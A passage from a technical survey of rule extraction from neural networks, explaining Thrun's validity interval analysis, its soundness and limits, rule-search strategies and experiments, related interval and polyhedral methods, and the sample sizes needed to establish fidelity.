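output = h1 + h2 + h3

The differences cancel, so the output is 1.5 for every input. But each hidden unit on its own can take any value from 0 to 1, so Gallant's method gives the output a range of 0 to 3. The test therefore rejects the rule "the output is below 2.4", even though it holds for every input. An output of 3 is impossible because h1 would need y = 0 while h2 would need y = 1.

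Later methods that use forward ranges have the same weakness. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives another small network that is robust (small changes to the input do not change its class) but that forward ranges cannot prove robust. The paper also shows that for some sets of points, forward ranges cannot prove any network with a single hidden layer robust.

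### An interval for every unit

Thrun assigns each unit, including inputs and outputs, a validity interval [a, b] that must contain the unit's activation. If we know nothing about a unit, its interval is [0, 1], the full range of the logistic function.

An activation vector lists the activations that the network produces in all its units for one input. Thrun calls it admissible if every activation lies in its unit's interval, and he calls a set of intervals consistent if at least one admissible vector exists. In the three-unit network, suppose that each input has the interval [0, 1] and each hidden unit has [0.9, 1]. This set is inconsistent even though no interval is empty, because the hidden activations always add up to 1.5, and activations in these intervals would add up to at least 2.7.

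Validity interval analysis checks for such inconsistencies by narrowing the intervals step by step, each time removing values that no admissible vector can contain. If an interval becomes empty, the set is inconsistent.

### One layer of weights

The basic step concerns a single layer of weights, which connects a layer P of preceding units to a layer S of succeeding units. The net input of unit i in S is

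net_i = Σ_k w_ik·x_k + θ_i

where x_k is the activation of unit k in P, w_ik is a weight and θ_i is the bias. The net input is linear in the activations x_k, but the activation of unit i is not, because of the squashing function. Thrun gets rid of the squashing function by applying its inverse to the two ends of the unit's interval. For the logistic function, the inverse is ln(a/(1 − a)), so an activation between 0.5 and 1 corresponds to any net input from 0 upwards, and one between 0.4 and 0.7 corresponds to a net input between −0.405 and 0.847. An interval always maps to an interval because the squashing function is monotonic.

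Writing [a'_i, b'_i] for the converted interval, the constraints on the layer are

a_k ≤ x_k ≤ b_k for every unit k in P
a'_i ≤ Σ_k w_ik·x_k + θ_i ≤ b'_i for every unit i in S

All of them are linear in the activations of P. Finding the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints is a linear program, which has well-known solution methods. Thrun used the Simplex algorithm.

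The analysis has two phases. The forward phase finds the smallest and largest net input that the constraints allow for each unit in S, and converts both into activations with the squashing function. Each of these new bounds replaces the old one if it narrows the unit's interval. The backward phase narrows the intervals of the units in P by minimising and maximising each x_k under the same constraints.

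The output unit from the background section, with a weight of 2 from each of two hidden units and a bias of −1.5, makes a convenient example. Suppose that both hidden activations lie between 0 and 0.4, and that we require an output of at least 0.5. The net input must then be at least 0:

2·h1 + 2·h2 − 1.5 ≥ 0

In the backward phase, h1 is smallest when h2 is at its maximum of 0.4, which gives h1 ≥ 0.35. The same lower bound holds for h2. In the forward phase, the largest net input is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.1, so the output is at most 0.525. One run narrows the hidden units' intervals from [0, 0.4] to [0.35, 0.4], and the output's from [0.5, 1] to [0.5, 0.525].

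If a network has several layers of weights, the analysis cycles through them repeatedly, one layer at a time. A hidden unit belongs to S for the weights below it and to P for the weights above it. When a restriction on the output narrows a hidden unit's interval, the next run on the weights below that unit starts from the narrower interval. Restrictions therefore travel both from the outputs to the inputs and from the inputs to the outputs.

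Each run on a layer of weights requires two linear programs for every unit in P and in S. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output needs 30 for the lower weights and 12 for the upper, or 42 per round. Thrun lists speed first among the limitations of his method, since each linear program can be slow to solve and checking a single rule takes many of them. Thrun notes that the method also applies to partially connected networks and to recurrent ones, in which activations feed back to earlier units, although he did not examine recurrent networks in the paper.

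### Assuming the opposite

A rule has the form "if the input lies in region I, the class is C". Suppose the network predicts C when its output exceeds a threshold Θ. To check the rule, Thrun assumes it fails for some input. The input units get the intervals that the rule prescribes, the output unit gets [0, Θ], the range for the opposite class, and all other units get [0, 1]. If narrowing leaves any interval empty, no input in the region can produce an output of Θ or less, so the rule is true.

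(Thrun also puts this in a second way, which is not quite right. He writes that an inconsistency proves "if I, then not C" to be incorrect, and that the original rule therefore holds. One input of class C would be enough to refute "if I, then not C", and that would not establish the rule for all the others. What the inconsistency shows is stronger, namely that no input in the region has the opposite class.)

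The perceptron from the background section outputs 1 when 6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 9 is above 0. To check the rule "if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the output is 1", validity interval analysis fixes those three values and assumes the output is 0, which requires 1 + 4·x3 ≤ 0. No x3 between 0 and 1 satisfies this, so the rule is proved.

Without the condition on x5, the assumption becomes 1 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 ≤ 0, or x5 ≥ x3 + 0.25. The backward phase narrows x5 to [0.25, 1] and x3 to [0, 0.75], then stops. No interval is empty, so the method does not accept the shorter rule. Since these are yes/no inputs, only x5 true and x3 false fit the remaining intervals, so the only cases left are the counterexamples from the background section.

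The assumption about the output also makes the method stronger than Gallant's. Without it, the output layer places no initial restriction on the hidden units. The forward phase on the lower weights then maximises and minimises each net input over the input ranges alone, which is Gallant's calculation, and later rounds don't narrow the intervals further. When the output must lie in [0, Θ], the backward phase can restrict the hidden units, and the restriction on one hidden unit then limits the others through the inputs they share.

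Networks with one output unit per class need a slightly different assumption. A rule for class C fails if some rival class R has an output at least as high. If all the output units use the same squashing function, and it rises strictly as the logistic function does, this is the same as saying that R's net input is at least as high as C's:

Σ_k (w_Rk − w_Ck)·x_k + θ_R − θ_C ≥ 0

This is one more linear constraint on the layer below the outputs, so we can add it to the linear programs. We make one check for each rival and accept the rule if every check ends in an empty interval. Gallant made the same comparison between G3 and G2 in 1987. Craven counts the ability to handle such constraints among the advantages of Thrun's method over Gallant's 1993 test.

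### Why an accepted rule is true

Leaving rounding aside, validity interval analysis is sound, meaning it never accepts a false rule. It is not complete, because it fails to confirm some true rules.

Validity interval analysis is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false rule. Suppose a rule is false, so that some input in its region has the opposite class. The activation vector for that input lies inside all the starting intervals and satisfies the net-input equations of every layer, because the network computes its activations by them. The vector is therefore among the candidates that the first linear program considers. The minimum of any quantity over the candidates is at most the vector's value, and the maximum is at least that value, so the new bound doesn't exclude the vector. The same reasoning applies to every later linear program, so no interval can become empty if a counterexample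 exists.

If the narrowing stops with no interval empty, the method does not settle whether the rule holds, because there may be a counterexample, as in the shortened perceptron rule, or there may be none. Any counterexample must lie in the narrowed region of inputs, so an obvious next step is to run the network on some inputs from that region.

### When the narrowing stops

The intervals must converge because a lower bound never falls and an upper bound never rises. Either the two cross, which proves the rule, or each approaches a limit. Thrun bases his claim of convergence on this argument, but it does not guarantee that the bounds reach their limits in a finite number of rounds.

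Maire (2000) showed in *On the convergence of validity interval analysis* that one run is enough for a network with a single layer of weights. The constraints describe one fixed set of activations of P, and the run finds the tightest interval for each unit that contains all its values in this set. Replacing the old intervals with the new ones removes nothing from the set, so a second run would find the same bounds. The check is therefore also exact for such a network when the inputs are real numbers, meaning that either the constraints contradict each other or some input in the region gives the opposite class.

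With more layers, each run can tighten the constraints for its neighbours, so the runs have to be repeated. Maire found an exponential average rate of convergence for these networks, meaning the remaining distance to the limit typically shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. Thrun observed reasonably fast convergence in all his experiments. A program can stop once the changes become negligible. By the soundness argument, every intermediate set of intervals is already valid, so stopping early cannot produce a false proof, though it may miss a proof that further rounds would have found.

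### Rules with M-of-N conditions

A linear program does not care whether a constraint restricts one activation or several at once. The precondition of a rule can therefore be any set of linear constraints on the inputs, not only a range for each. Craven points out that this covers M-of-N rules. For the perceptron's condition 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, the constraint is

x2 + x3 + (1 − x5) ≥ 2

and we can add this line to the linear programs for the lowest layer of weights.

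In the perceptron, the single rule "if x1 is true and 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} holds, the output is 1" covers everything that the three conjunctive rules cover, so one check replaces three. With x1 = 1, the net input is 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 − 3, which equals 4·s − 7, where s = x2 + x3 + (1 − x5). The rule requires s to be at least 2, so the net input is at least 1, which contradicts the assumption that it is 0 or less.

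The linear program has a minor limitation because it allows yes/no inputs to take fractional values between 0 and 1. Any rule it proves for this larger set of inputs also holds for the real ones, but it can fail to prove a true rule. Suppose a rule requires that no two of x1, x2 and x3 are true together, written as 1-of-{not x1, not x2} and the matching conditions for the other two pairs. With yes/no values, x1 + x2 + x3 is at most 1. The linear program can set all three to 0.5, which satisfies every condition and gives a sum of 1.5. If the rule depended on the sum staying below 1.2, for example, it would be true but the linear program could not prove it. This problem requires overlapping M-of-N conditions, which TREPAN bans from any single path of its trees.

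### The three-unit network again

Thrun's method can confirm that the three-unit network's output is below 2.4, which Gallant's test could not do. It starts by assuming the opposite, that the output is at least 2.4.

In the upper layer, the activations of the three hidden units must add up to at least 2.4. No activation can exceed 1, so any two add up to at most 2, and the third must be at least 0.4.

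In the lower layer, the linear programs work with x, y and z directly. They have to respect h1 ≥ 0.4, h2 ≥ 0.4 and h3 ≥ 0.4, which amount to

x − y ≥ −0.2, y − z ≥ −0.2, z − x ≥ −0.2

Adding the last two gives y − x ≥ −0.4, so x − y is at most 0.4 and h1 is at most 0.7. By symmetry, the same limit applies to h2 and h3.

Back in the upper layer, three units of at most 0.7 add up to at most 2.1. The assumption requires a sum of at least 2.4, so the output's interval is empty, which proves the rule.

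For a rule "the output is below t", the same steps give a general formula. If every hidden unit is at most U, each must be at least t − 2U. The lower layer then limits each of them to 1.5 − 2·(t − 2U), since the three always add up to 1.5. The process starts with U = 1, and the new limit is 5.5 − 2t. This is below 1 only if t is above 2.25. Some cases take more than one round:

| Assumed output | Round | Each hidden unit is at least | Each hidden unit is at most | Largest possible output |
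|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.1: contradiction |
| At least 2.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5: contradiction |
| At least 2.26 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 2.94 |
| | 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| | 3 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.74: contradiction |
| At least 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 3: no further change |
| At least 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3: no change at all |

For a threshold just above 2.25, the first round barely moves the intervals, but each later round moves them further than the one before. At exactly 2.25, the lower bounds rise to 0.25 and then the process stalls. The upper bounds stay where they are because the lower layer can produce h1 = 1 with h2 and h3 both at 0.25 (x = 1, z = 0.5, y = 0). At a threshold of 2, the lower bounds don't move either.

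The rule is true for every threshold above 1.5. Gallant's test confirms it only for thresholds above 3, where the rule could hardly fail, and Thrun's method confirms it for thresholds above 2.25. For thresholds between 1.5 and 2.25, the rule is true but neither method proves it.

### Why true rules stay unproved

Thrun writes that his linear programs analyse each layer of weights independently, which makes the narrowing of intervals "overly careful" and can prevent the method from detecting correct rules. Craven describes the same fault as an assumption that the hidden units in a layer act independently.

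In the example, information is lost between the lower and upper layers. The linear programs for the lower layer contain the weights from x, y and z, which imply that the hidden activations add up to 1.5. But each program gives a bound on one unit, so the upper layer receives only one interval per unit and adds the three units without the constraint that links them. Geometrically, the hidden activations that the network can produce form a flat hexagon inside a cube, but the upper layer uses the whole cube.

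If the analysis assumes that the output is at least 2, hidden activations of 1, 1 and 0, in any order, satisfy that assumption in the upper layer, so each hidden unit can still be anywhere from 0 to 1. In the lower layer, each hidden unit can also be anywhere from 0 to 1 for some choice of inputs. Neither layer on its own conflicts with the assumption, so repeating the analysis never narrows the intervals.

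A single linear program over both layers would settle this case, since the whole network is linear. It would contain the equation h1 + h2 + h3 = 1.5 and the assumption that the same sum is at least 2, which contradict each other. This does not work directly for networks with squashing functions, because the relation between their inputs and hidden activations is not linear. Thrun considers replacing linear programming with a non-linear method that handles several layers together. He expects it to confirm more general rules, but warns that efficient methods of this type might produce rules that do not describe the network accurately. A non-linear search for the highest output can stop at a local maximum, miss a higher one, and so lead the checker to accept a false rule. Thrun's method avoids this risk but fails to confirm some true rules.

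Another remedy is to pass unions of polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces at any angle, between the layers instead of intervals. Maire (1999), in *Rule-extraction by backpropagation of polyhedra*, passes them back from the output to the input and reports that the fidelity of the resulting rules can be made arbitrarily high. In the three-unit network, the assumption "the output is at least 2" would be passed back as the single region h1 + h2 + h3 ≥ 2. Rewritten in terms of x, y and z, this becomes 1.5 ≥ 2, which is impossible. Later methods keep linear relations between layers for the same reason, and a later section applies one to this network.

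Smaller regions also help, without any change to the method. Cutting the range of each input in half gives eight boxes, and we can check "the output is below 2" in each. In the box where all three inputs are between 0 and 0.5, the hidden units start out between 0.25 and 0.75. An output of at least 2 requires each of them to be at least 0.5, and because they add up to 1.5, each must be exactly 0.5. The output is then 1.5, which contradicts the assumption that it is at least 2. The other seven boxes also end in contradictions, which proves the rule for the whole input space. But halving every range of a network with 20 inputs gives more than a million boxes, so much depends on which regions the search proposes and how it divides them (the subject of the next section).

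### Rounding error

Thrun writes that the rules his method extracts "can be proven to exactly describe the network". The proof assumes that the linear programs are solved exactly. A computer running the Simplex algorithm rounds to limited precision after every operation, so the maximum it computes can be slightly below the true one. If the true maximum just reaches the threshold and the computed one falls just below it, the program will report an empty interval and accept a false rule.

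Rounding error is harmless for most of the rules in this section. The perceptron's M-of-N rule, for example, holds with a margin of 1 in the net input, which is many billions of times larger than the rounding errors in a sum of five terms. The error matters for rules that only just hold. These may not be rare, because Thrun's search enlarges a rule in small steps as long as the proof succeeds, which tends to push the rule towards the boundary between the classes.

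Thrun's paper does not discuss rounding. A program could require bounds to cross by a clear margin before it treats an interval as empty. It could also check the contradiction in exact arithmetic, without trusting the solver. When a set of linear constraints has no solution, some sum of multiples of them always gives an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1, and anyone can verify that sum. Even then, the proof applies only to the network's equations. The program that classifies the patients also rounds its sums, so it may return a different class from the equations for an input almost exactly on the boundary.

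## How Thrun's method searches for rules, and what it found

Validity interval analysis can only check proposed rules, so describing a whole network also requires a way to generate them. The search method affects how many rules are found, how general they are and how long the work takes. Thrun describes two searches, one that starts from a single input and works outwards and one that starts from the whole input space and divides it up.

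### Growing a box around an example

The first search starts with one input and the class C that the network gives it. It represents the input as a box of intervals, each containing a single value, such as [0.2, 0.2] for the first feature. The rule "if the input is exactly this one, the class is C" is trivially true. The program widens the intervals slightly, checks the rule for the larger box, and repeats this as long as the check succeeds. When a bound reaches the end of its feature's range, it no longer restricts anything and drops out of the rule, so the final rule can have as few as one or two conditions.

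Thrun does not say in what order the sides should grow, though the order affects how much of the input space the final box covers. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and a single output unit that predicts class A when x + y is below 1, and the search starts from x = 0.2 and y = 0.2. If both features widen in equal steps, the final box runs from 0 to just under 0.5 on each, which is about a quarter of the input space. If x widens as far as it can first, it reaches almost 0.8. The upper bound on y then cannot increase, and the final box covers only about 16% of the space.

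Small steps are also slower than necessary. If the check succeeds for a box, it succeeds for every smaller box inside it, so a program could find where a side has to stop by repeatedly halving the interval that could contain that point. Ten checks would locate it to within a thousandth of the feature's range.

A box stops growing where the proof fails, and this can happen a long way from any boundary between classes. The three-unit network from the last section has an output of 1.5 for every input, so the rule "the output is below 2" is true everywhere. Consider a box with one corner at x = y = z = 0 and sides of length a, b and c. The highest activations of the three hidden units are 0.5 + a/2, 0.5 + b/2 and 0.5 + c/2, which add up to

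S = 1.5 + (a + b + c)/2

If S is below 2.5, one round of Thrun's check lowers each of these three maxima by 2.5 − S, and they fall faster every round until a contradiction appears. Otherwise they stay where they are. The check therefore succeeds only when a + b + c is below 2. The largest box that passes has three sides of just under 2/3 and covers 30% of the input space, so the search would need several rules to describe a network whose output never changes.

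### Splitting a conjecture that is too general

The second search keeps a list of unproved conjectures. It begins with the two most general ones, "every input has class C" and "no input has class C". When the check confirms a conjecture, the program removes it from the list along with its opposite. Otherwise, it replaces the conjecture with more specific ones that together cover the same inputs, for instance by cutting the box in two. The search ends when the list is empty.

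On the perceptron from the background section, neither starting conjecture is true. Suppose the program splits on x1, then x2, then x3, then x5, and only where it has to:

| Region | Output |
|---|---|
| x1 false | 0 |
| x1 true, x2 and x3 false | 0 |
| x1, x2 and x3 true | 1 |
| x1 and x2 true, x3 false, x5 false | 1 |
| x1 and x2 true, x3 false, x5 true | 0 |
| x1 and x3 true, x2 false, x5 false | 1 |
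| x1 and x3 true, x2 false, x5 true | 0 |

These seven rules cover all 32 inputs, and no two of them overlap. Box growing guarantees neither property. But some of the rules are longer than they need to be. The fourth requires x3 to be false, though the output is 1 either way. The extra condition is there only because the program split on x3 before x5. A first split on x4, which has no effect on the output, would have doubled the table.

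With discrete features, as Thrun notes, this is a breadth-first search through a graph of rules, and its size grows exponentially, as described in the background section. With real-valued features, the search may never finish. A slanted boundary between two classes always passes through the interior of some boxes, and splitting those boxes always leaves some smaller boxes that the boundary still crosses.

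Thrun also suggests taking conjectures from a decision tree. A program could train the tree on the network's training data, turn each path from the root to a leaf into a rule, and check the rules with validity interval analysis. He describes this in two sentences and reports no test of it. His tree would learn the true labels, so its rules would be false of the network wherever the network's answers differ from those labels. A tree grown from the network's own answers, as TREPAN's is, should supply better candidates, and the linear programs accept its M-of-N tests. But one exception anywhere in a leaf's region makes the check fail, so the program would still need a way to split the leaves that fail.

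### A robot arm above a table

Thrun tested the box-growing search on a Mitsubishi RV-M1, a robot arm with five joints mounted on a table. His network took the joint angles and estimated the three-dimensional position of the arm's tip and the tip's angle to the table. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table and damage the robot. He called a combination safe if the tip's estimated height was zero or more, and looked for rules that use the joint angles to distinguish safe combinations from unsafe ones.

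Thrun trained the network, which had five hidden units and four outputs, on 8,192 examples. The paper gives it four inputs, but this must be a slip, because the arm has five joints and each rule starts with ten bounds, two for each joint. The program picked joint configurations at random. It skipped any that an earlier rule already covered and grew a new box around each of the others.

The first three columns below come from the paper, which counts rules for both classes. The last follows from them by arithmetic.

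| Rules | Average share of the space per rule | Share covered by all of them together | New space per rule since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 9.79% | 30.2% | 3.0% |
| First 100 | 2.59% | 47.8% | 0.20% |
| First 1,000 | 1.20% | 61.6% | 0.015% |
| First 10,000 | 0.335% | 84.4% | 0.0025% |

In the paper's table, 10 rules cover 30.2% of the space and 100 cover less than half. The number needed to cover more than half is probably between 100 and 200, not the average of 11 given in the text.

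The boxes overlap a great deal. The volumes of the first ten add up to 98% of the space, but together they cover only 30% of it. Among the last 9,000 rules, the average box covers about 0.24% of the space but adds only 0.0025% of new coverage, so roughly 99% of it overlaps earlier boxes. One would expect this from the way the search works, because a new box starts from an uncovered point near the boundary and grows most easily back towards the middle of the class, which the early rules already cover.

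The best rules are impressive all the same. Starting from joint angles of 30°, 80°, 20°, 60° and −20°, the search arrived at this rule:

if joint 2 is at most 90.5° and joint 3 is at most 27.3°, the configuration is safe

Only two of the ten bounds remained in the rule, which covers 17.1% of the space of joint angles. Thrun writes that the search often found rules this general. They came from starting points well inside a class. Rules found close to the boundary, where the tip is near the table, were much narrower.

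The rule guarantees only that the network's estimate of the height is never below zero. The paper describes the network as considerably accurate but gives no error figure. If the estimate were two centimetres too high for some configuration, a rule that is correct about the network could classify that configuration as safe even though the real arm would hit the table.

### The MONK's problems

Thrun reports his results on the MONK's problems in one sentence. These are three artificial tasks published in 1991 to compare learning programs. Each describes imaginary robots by six features with two to four possible values each, which allows 432 different robots, and uses a short logical rule to define which robots belong to the class. Rules extracted from a network trained on one of these problems can therefore be compared with the rule that generated the data. Thrun states that validity interval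 analysis recovered compact versions of the target concepts from networks whose weights were already public, and he refers to his earlier Bonn report, *Extracting Provably Correct Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, for the details.

The claim is believable because discrete features remove the main difficulty in the robot-arm experiment. But the sentence includes no rule count or running time, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on such problems.

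### What the search costs

The robot-arm network needs 32 linear programs per round, by the count in the last section, if the check looks only at the output for height. If growing one box took 100 checks of one round each, which is a guess, 10,000 rules would take 32 million linear programs. Thrun gives no timings. He says he extracted rules from larger networks in reasonable amounts of time, but warns that searching without knowledge of the subject can be extremely slow. He describes the search that Craven and Shavlik proposed in 1994 as more efficient and says it could be combined with his check.

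Thrun's 10,000 rules are also far harder to read than the network, which has five inputs, five hidden units, four outputs and 54 weights and biases.

### Why 10,000 rules were not enough

Thrun attributes the missing 15.6% to the shape of the boundary. He writes that it is highly non-linear, so no finite number of rules will ever cover the whole space. The conclusion is right, but a finite number of rules couldn't cover the space with a straight boundary either, if it ran at an angle to the axes.

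The two-input network that predicts class A when x + y is below 1 makes this easy to see. Class A fills a triangle with half the area of the input square. Fully grown boxes all reach down to x = 0 and y = 0, so together they form a staircase under the slanted line, and the small triangles above the steps stay uncovered. With n boxes placed as well as possible, the uncovered share of class A is

1/(n + 1)

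One box leaves half of the region uncovered, nine leave 10%, and 99 leave 1%. With more inputs, the number of boxes needed grows much faster. Boxes of side s leave a gap about s thick along the boundary, and lining the boundary takes on the order of (1/s)^(d−1) boxes, where d is the number of inputs that affect the class. Halving the gap takes twice as many boxes with two such inputs and 16 times as many with five.

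Turning the robot arm's base does not change the height of its tip, so at most four joints should matter, and halving the uncovered space should take up to eight times as many rules. The last row of the table is roughly consistent with this, since ten times as many rules cut the uncovered space from 38.4% to 15.6%, a factor of about 2.5. At that rate, covering 99% of the space would take around ten million rules.

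Some of the gap may have another cause, because the search also stops early when a true rule is too hard to prove, as in the three-unit network. Thrun's figures don't distinguish the two causes. If a box stopped growing far from the table, he could easily have checked why by running the network on points just outside it and looking for one with the opposite class.

At the end of his paper, Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact, and wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description". His own experiment supports this conclusion, but it applies only to complete descriptions. The rule on joints 2 and 3 is short and exact and covers 17% of the space, and an engineer can use it without the other 9,999 rules.

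Thrun also suggested that his method was promising for deep networks, because methods that approximate each unit accumulate errors from layer to layer. Validity interval analysis avoids wrong rules at any depth, but at every layer it ignores how the hidden units' activations depend on each other, so it would presumably prove fewer of the true rules in a deeper network.

### Growing boxes without linear programs

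Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003), in *A New Rule Extraction Algorithm based on Interval Arithmetic*, kept the idea of growing a box from a point but dropped the linear programs. Their program passes the box forwards through the network as Gallant's test does, which gives a range for each output unit. It then compares these ranges with a target, [0.5, 1] for the class of the starting point and [0, 0.5] for all the others, and measures the error

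E = ¼ · Σ_k [(t_k^U − o_k^U)² + (t_k^L − o_k^L)²]

where t and o are the target and actual ranges of output k, and U and L mark their upper and lower ends. Gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, then adjusts the ends of the input intervals to reduce E.

Reducing the error makes the box grow. If the starting point gives an output of 0.9, the output range is [0.9, 0.9], which is too narrow for the target [0.5, 1]. The error falls only if the input intervals widen, stretching the output range towards 0.5 and 1. Once the range nears these limits, the box usually touches the edge of the class. Gradient descent does not guarantee that the final range stays inside the target, but the forward pass shows whether it does.

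The program finds new starting points by scanning the input space on a regular grid for points that no rule covers yet. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that this scan grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and they chose data sets with at most six. At a spacing of 0.2, six inputs give 46,656 grid points, and twenty would give about 3.7 × 10^15.

They trained ten networks on each of four data sets and measured coverage on random points for which exactly one output unit was active:

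| Data set | Grid spacing | Average number of rules | Share of points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance scale | 0.2 | 331 | 74% |
| Balance scale | 0.13 | 746 | 83% |
| Liver disorders | 0.2 | 6,357 | 93% |
| Liver disorders | 0.13 | 19,290 | 85% |
| MONK's 1 | 0.2 | 8,900 | 81% |
| MONK's 1 | 0.13 | 47,211 | 81% |
| MONK's 2 | 0.2 | 7,288 | 93% |
| MONK's 2 | 0.13 | 12,943 | 83% |

The paper emphasises its best cases, in which one rule covered more than 85% of the space or 64 rules covered all of it. These are the smallest rule sets among the ten networks. If a single rule covers 88% of the points, the network gives nearly all points the same class, and any method could describe it easily.

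The averages are much less encouraging. The first MONK's problem has 432 possible cases, so a list of them with the network's answers would cover every case and be less than a hundredth as long as the 47,211 rules. The rules describe input values between the cases, which match no possible robot. On two of the data sets, the finer grid also produced more rules and lower coverage, which the paper does not explain.

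On the balance-scale data, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues added rules from random points that the first set had missed, which raised coverage to 95% with 2,963 rules. In *Rule extraction from neural networks by interval propagation*, Palade, Neagu and Puscasu combined interval propagation with a procedure for inverting the network, and tested the method on a standard control problem.

### Regions with slanted sides

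Regions with slanted sides can fit a slanted boundary better than boxes do. The triangle x + y < 1 takes infinitely many boxes to describe but only one linear condition. Maire uses such regions in the unions of polyhedra described in the last section. He treats rule extraction as the inversion problem of finding all the inputs that lead to a given region of outputs.

Going back through a layer of weights is simple, because a linear condition on net inputs is also a linear condition on the activations below. The squashing functions are harder. Suppose an output unit predicts the class when two hidden activations satisfy h1 + h2 ≥ 0.75. As a condition on the hidden units' net inputs n1 and n2, this becomes

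1/(1 + e^(−n1)) + 1/(1 + e^(−n2)) ≥ 0.75

The points (0.847, −2.944) and (−2.944, 0.847) both lie on the edge of this region, with activations of 0.7 and 0.05, which sum to 0.75. At their midpoint the activations sum to only 0.52, so it lies outside. A convex region contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so no single convex region with flat sides can match this one. A union of several can come close, and adding more pieces can make the fidelity as high as one likes, but the number of pieces grows at each layer.

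Stephan Breutel and Maire later added a further approximation, based on non-linear optimisation, to make the approach work on larger networks. This line of work, which became known as validity polyhedral analysis, replaces Thrun's intervals with polyhedra so that constraints linking several hidden units can be carried from one layer to the next. It also brings back the risk that made Thrun wary of non-linear methods. If the optimiser stops at a local maximum, it may place a face of the polyhedron too far in, causing the method to accept a false rule.

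The curved regions never arise in networks whose units are plain thresholds, because each hidden unit is either on or off and switches along a straight line. Melnik and Pollack (1999) used this in their Decision Intersection Boundary Algorithm, which computes a threshold network's decision regions as polyhedra. They applied it to networks for tasks such as recognising vowels and predicting the direction of the S&P 500 stock index.

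Slanted regions are harder to read than boxes. Most people can follow "joint 2 is at most 90.5°", but a condition that compares a weighted sum of 20 measurements with a threshold is not much clearer than the network's own first layer. Readability matters less if the rules are for checking a network before use. In 2005, Brian Taylor and Marjorie Darrah proposed using rule extraction to verify and validate networks in safety-critical systems. Gaps in coverage can also be acceptable there. An operator of Thrun's robot arm could refuse every configuration that no "safe" rule covers. This would rule out some harmless movements, but an approved configuration could hit the table only if the network was wrong.

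## What sampled agreement shows and what interval proofs show

In Craven and Shavlik's paper, TREPAN's heart-disease trees agreed with their networks on 94.1% of held-back patients. This fidelity score estimates how often the trees and networks would agree on patients from the same population. A rule proved in Thrun's robot-arm experiment covers every one of the infinitely many combinations of joint angles with joint 2 at most 90.5° and joint 3 at most 27.3°, and the network classifies them all as safe. The rule gives no information about combinations outside that region.

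Neither sampled agreement nor an interval proof shows that the network's predictions are correct. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear model closely matched a network's predictions of medical insurance costs but underperformed at predicting the actual costs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which examines open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, reports that two models can also make matching predictions while relying on different parts of the input.

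### How many agreeing inputs are enough

Suppose a tree and a network disagree on a share ε of inputs. If we draw n inputs independently from the same distribution, the two agree on all of them with probability (1 − ε)^n. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that they disagree on less than ε, we need enough agreeing inputs to make this probability at most δ:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

| Disagreement to rule out | Inputs needed for 95% confidence | For 99% | For 99.9% |
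|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 460,000 | about 690,000 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes little more than twice as many inputs, but just halving the tolerance ε doubles the sample.

TREPAN's approximate formula requires 52 inputs, and with that many, a node with exactly 5% disagreement would pass 6.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. At the stricter level in Craven's thesis, the formula requires 103 inputs when 90 would be enough.

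Real test sets are often too small for strong claims about fidelity. Each of Craven's heart-disease trees was tested on about 30 held-back patients. Even if a tree agreed with its network on all 30, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 9.5% of cases. With queries, we can make the test as large as we like. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 queries are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true fidelity is at most one percentage point below the measured fidelity. But if an instance model generates those inputs, the test measures fidelity only on the kind of cases that model generates.

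### Many leaves, and tests chosen by looking

The calculation above covers one claim, but a tree involves one claim per leaf. The version of TREPAN in Craven and Shavlik's paper allows 15 internal nodes, and so 16 leaves. In the worst case, where every leaf has just over 5% disagreement, 16 independent checks at the 5% level would wrongly pass at least one leaf 56% of the time. To keep the joint risk at 5%, each check needs a level of 0.05/16, which raises the sample from 59 to 113 per leaf. TREPAN checks every new node, not only the leaves, and a tree of this size can have up to 30 of them. Thirty checks would require a sample of 125 per node.

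A single test of the whole tree still takes only 59 inputs. But a leaf that 1% of cases reach would probably receive at most one of them, so we would learn almost nothing about that leaf from the test.

Another problem arises when the same inputs both choose a tree's tests and check its leaves. Suppose a node has 1,000 candidate tests, each of which would create a branch with 52 inputs sampled from a region where the network gives one input in ten a different class. Each branch has a probability of 0.9^52, or about 0.4%, of looking unanimous. About four of the 1,000 should therefore look unanimous by luck, and a learner that searches for pure branches will find them. TREPAN reduces this risk by drawing new inputs for each child node, though the training examples that reach a child have already helped to choose the test above it. The clean solution is to test the finished tree on inputs that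 played no part in building it.

### What a sample misses

Suppose the network misbehaves in a region that contains one input in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs, the minimum per node in Craven's thesis, has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of missing that region. We would need about 230,000 inputs for a 90% chance of hitting it.

TREPAN is more likely to sample the exception if its tests lead towards that region. At a node that one input in 1,000 reaches, an exception of this size makes up 1% of the inputs that arrive, so 10,000 inputs drawn for that node would almost certainly include some of it. But TREPAN expands nodes where it finds disagreement in the sample, so an exception that never appears in a sample doesn't lead to further tests.

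Whether a rare exception to a rule matters depends on the use. In a system that handles a million cases a year, one exception in 100,000 cases means ten a year, which may be tolerable in a telephone network but not for a robot arm beside a person. Validity interval analysis is sound, so the rules it accepts have no exceptions, however rare.

### What learning theory adds

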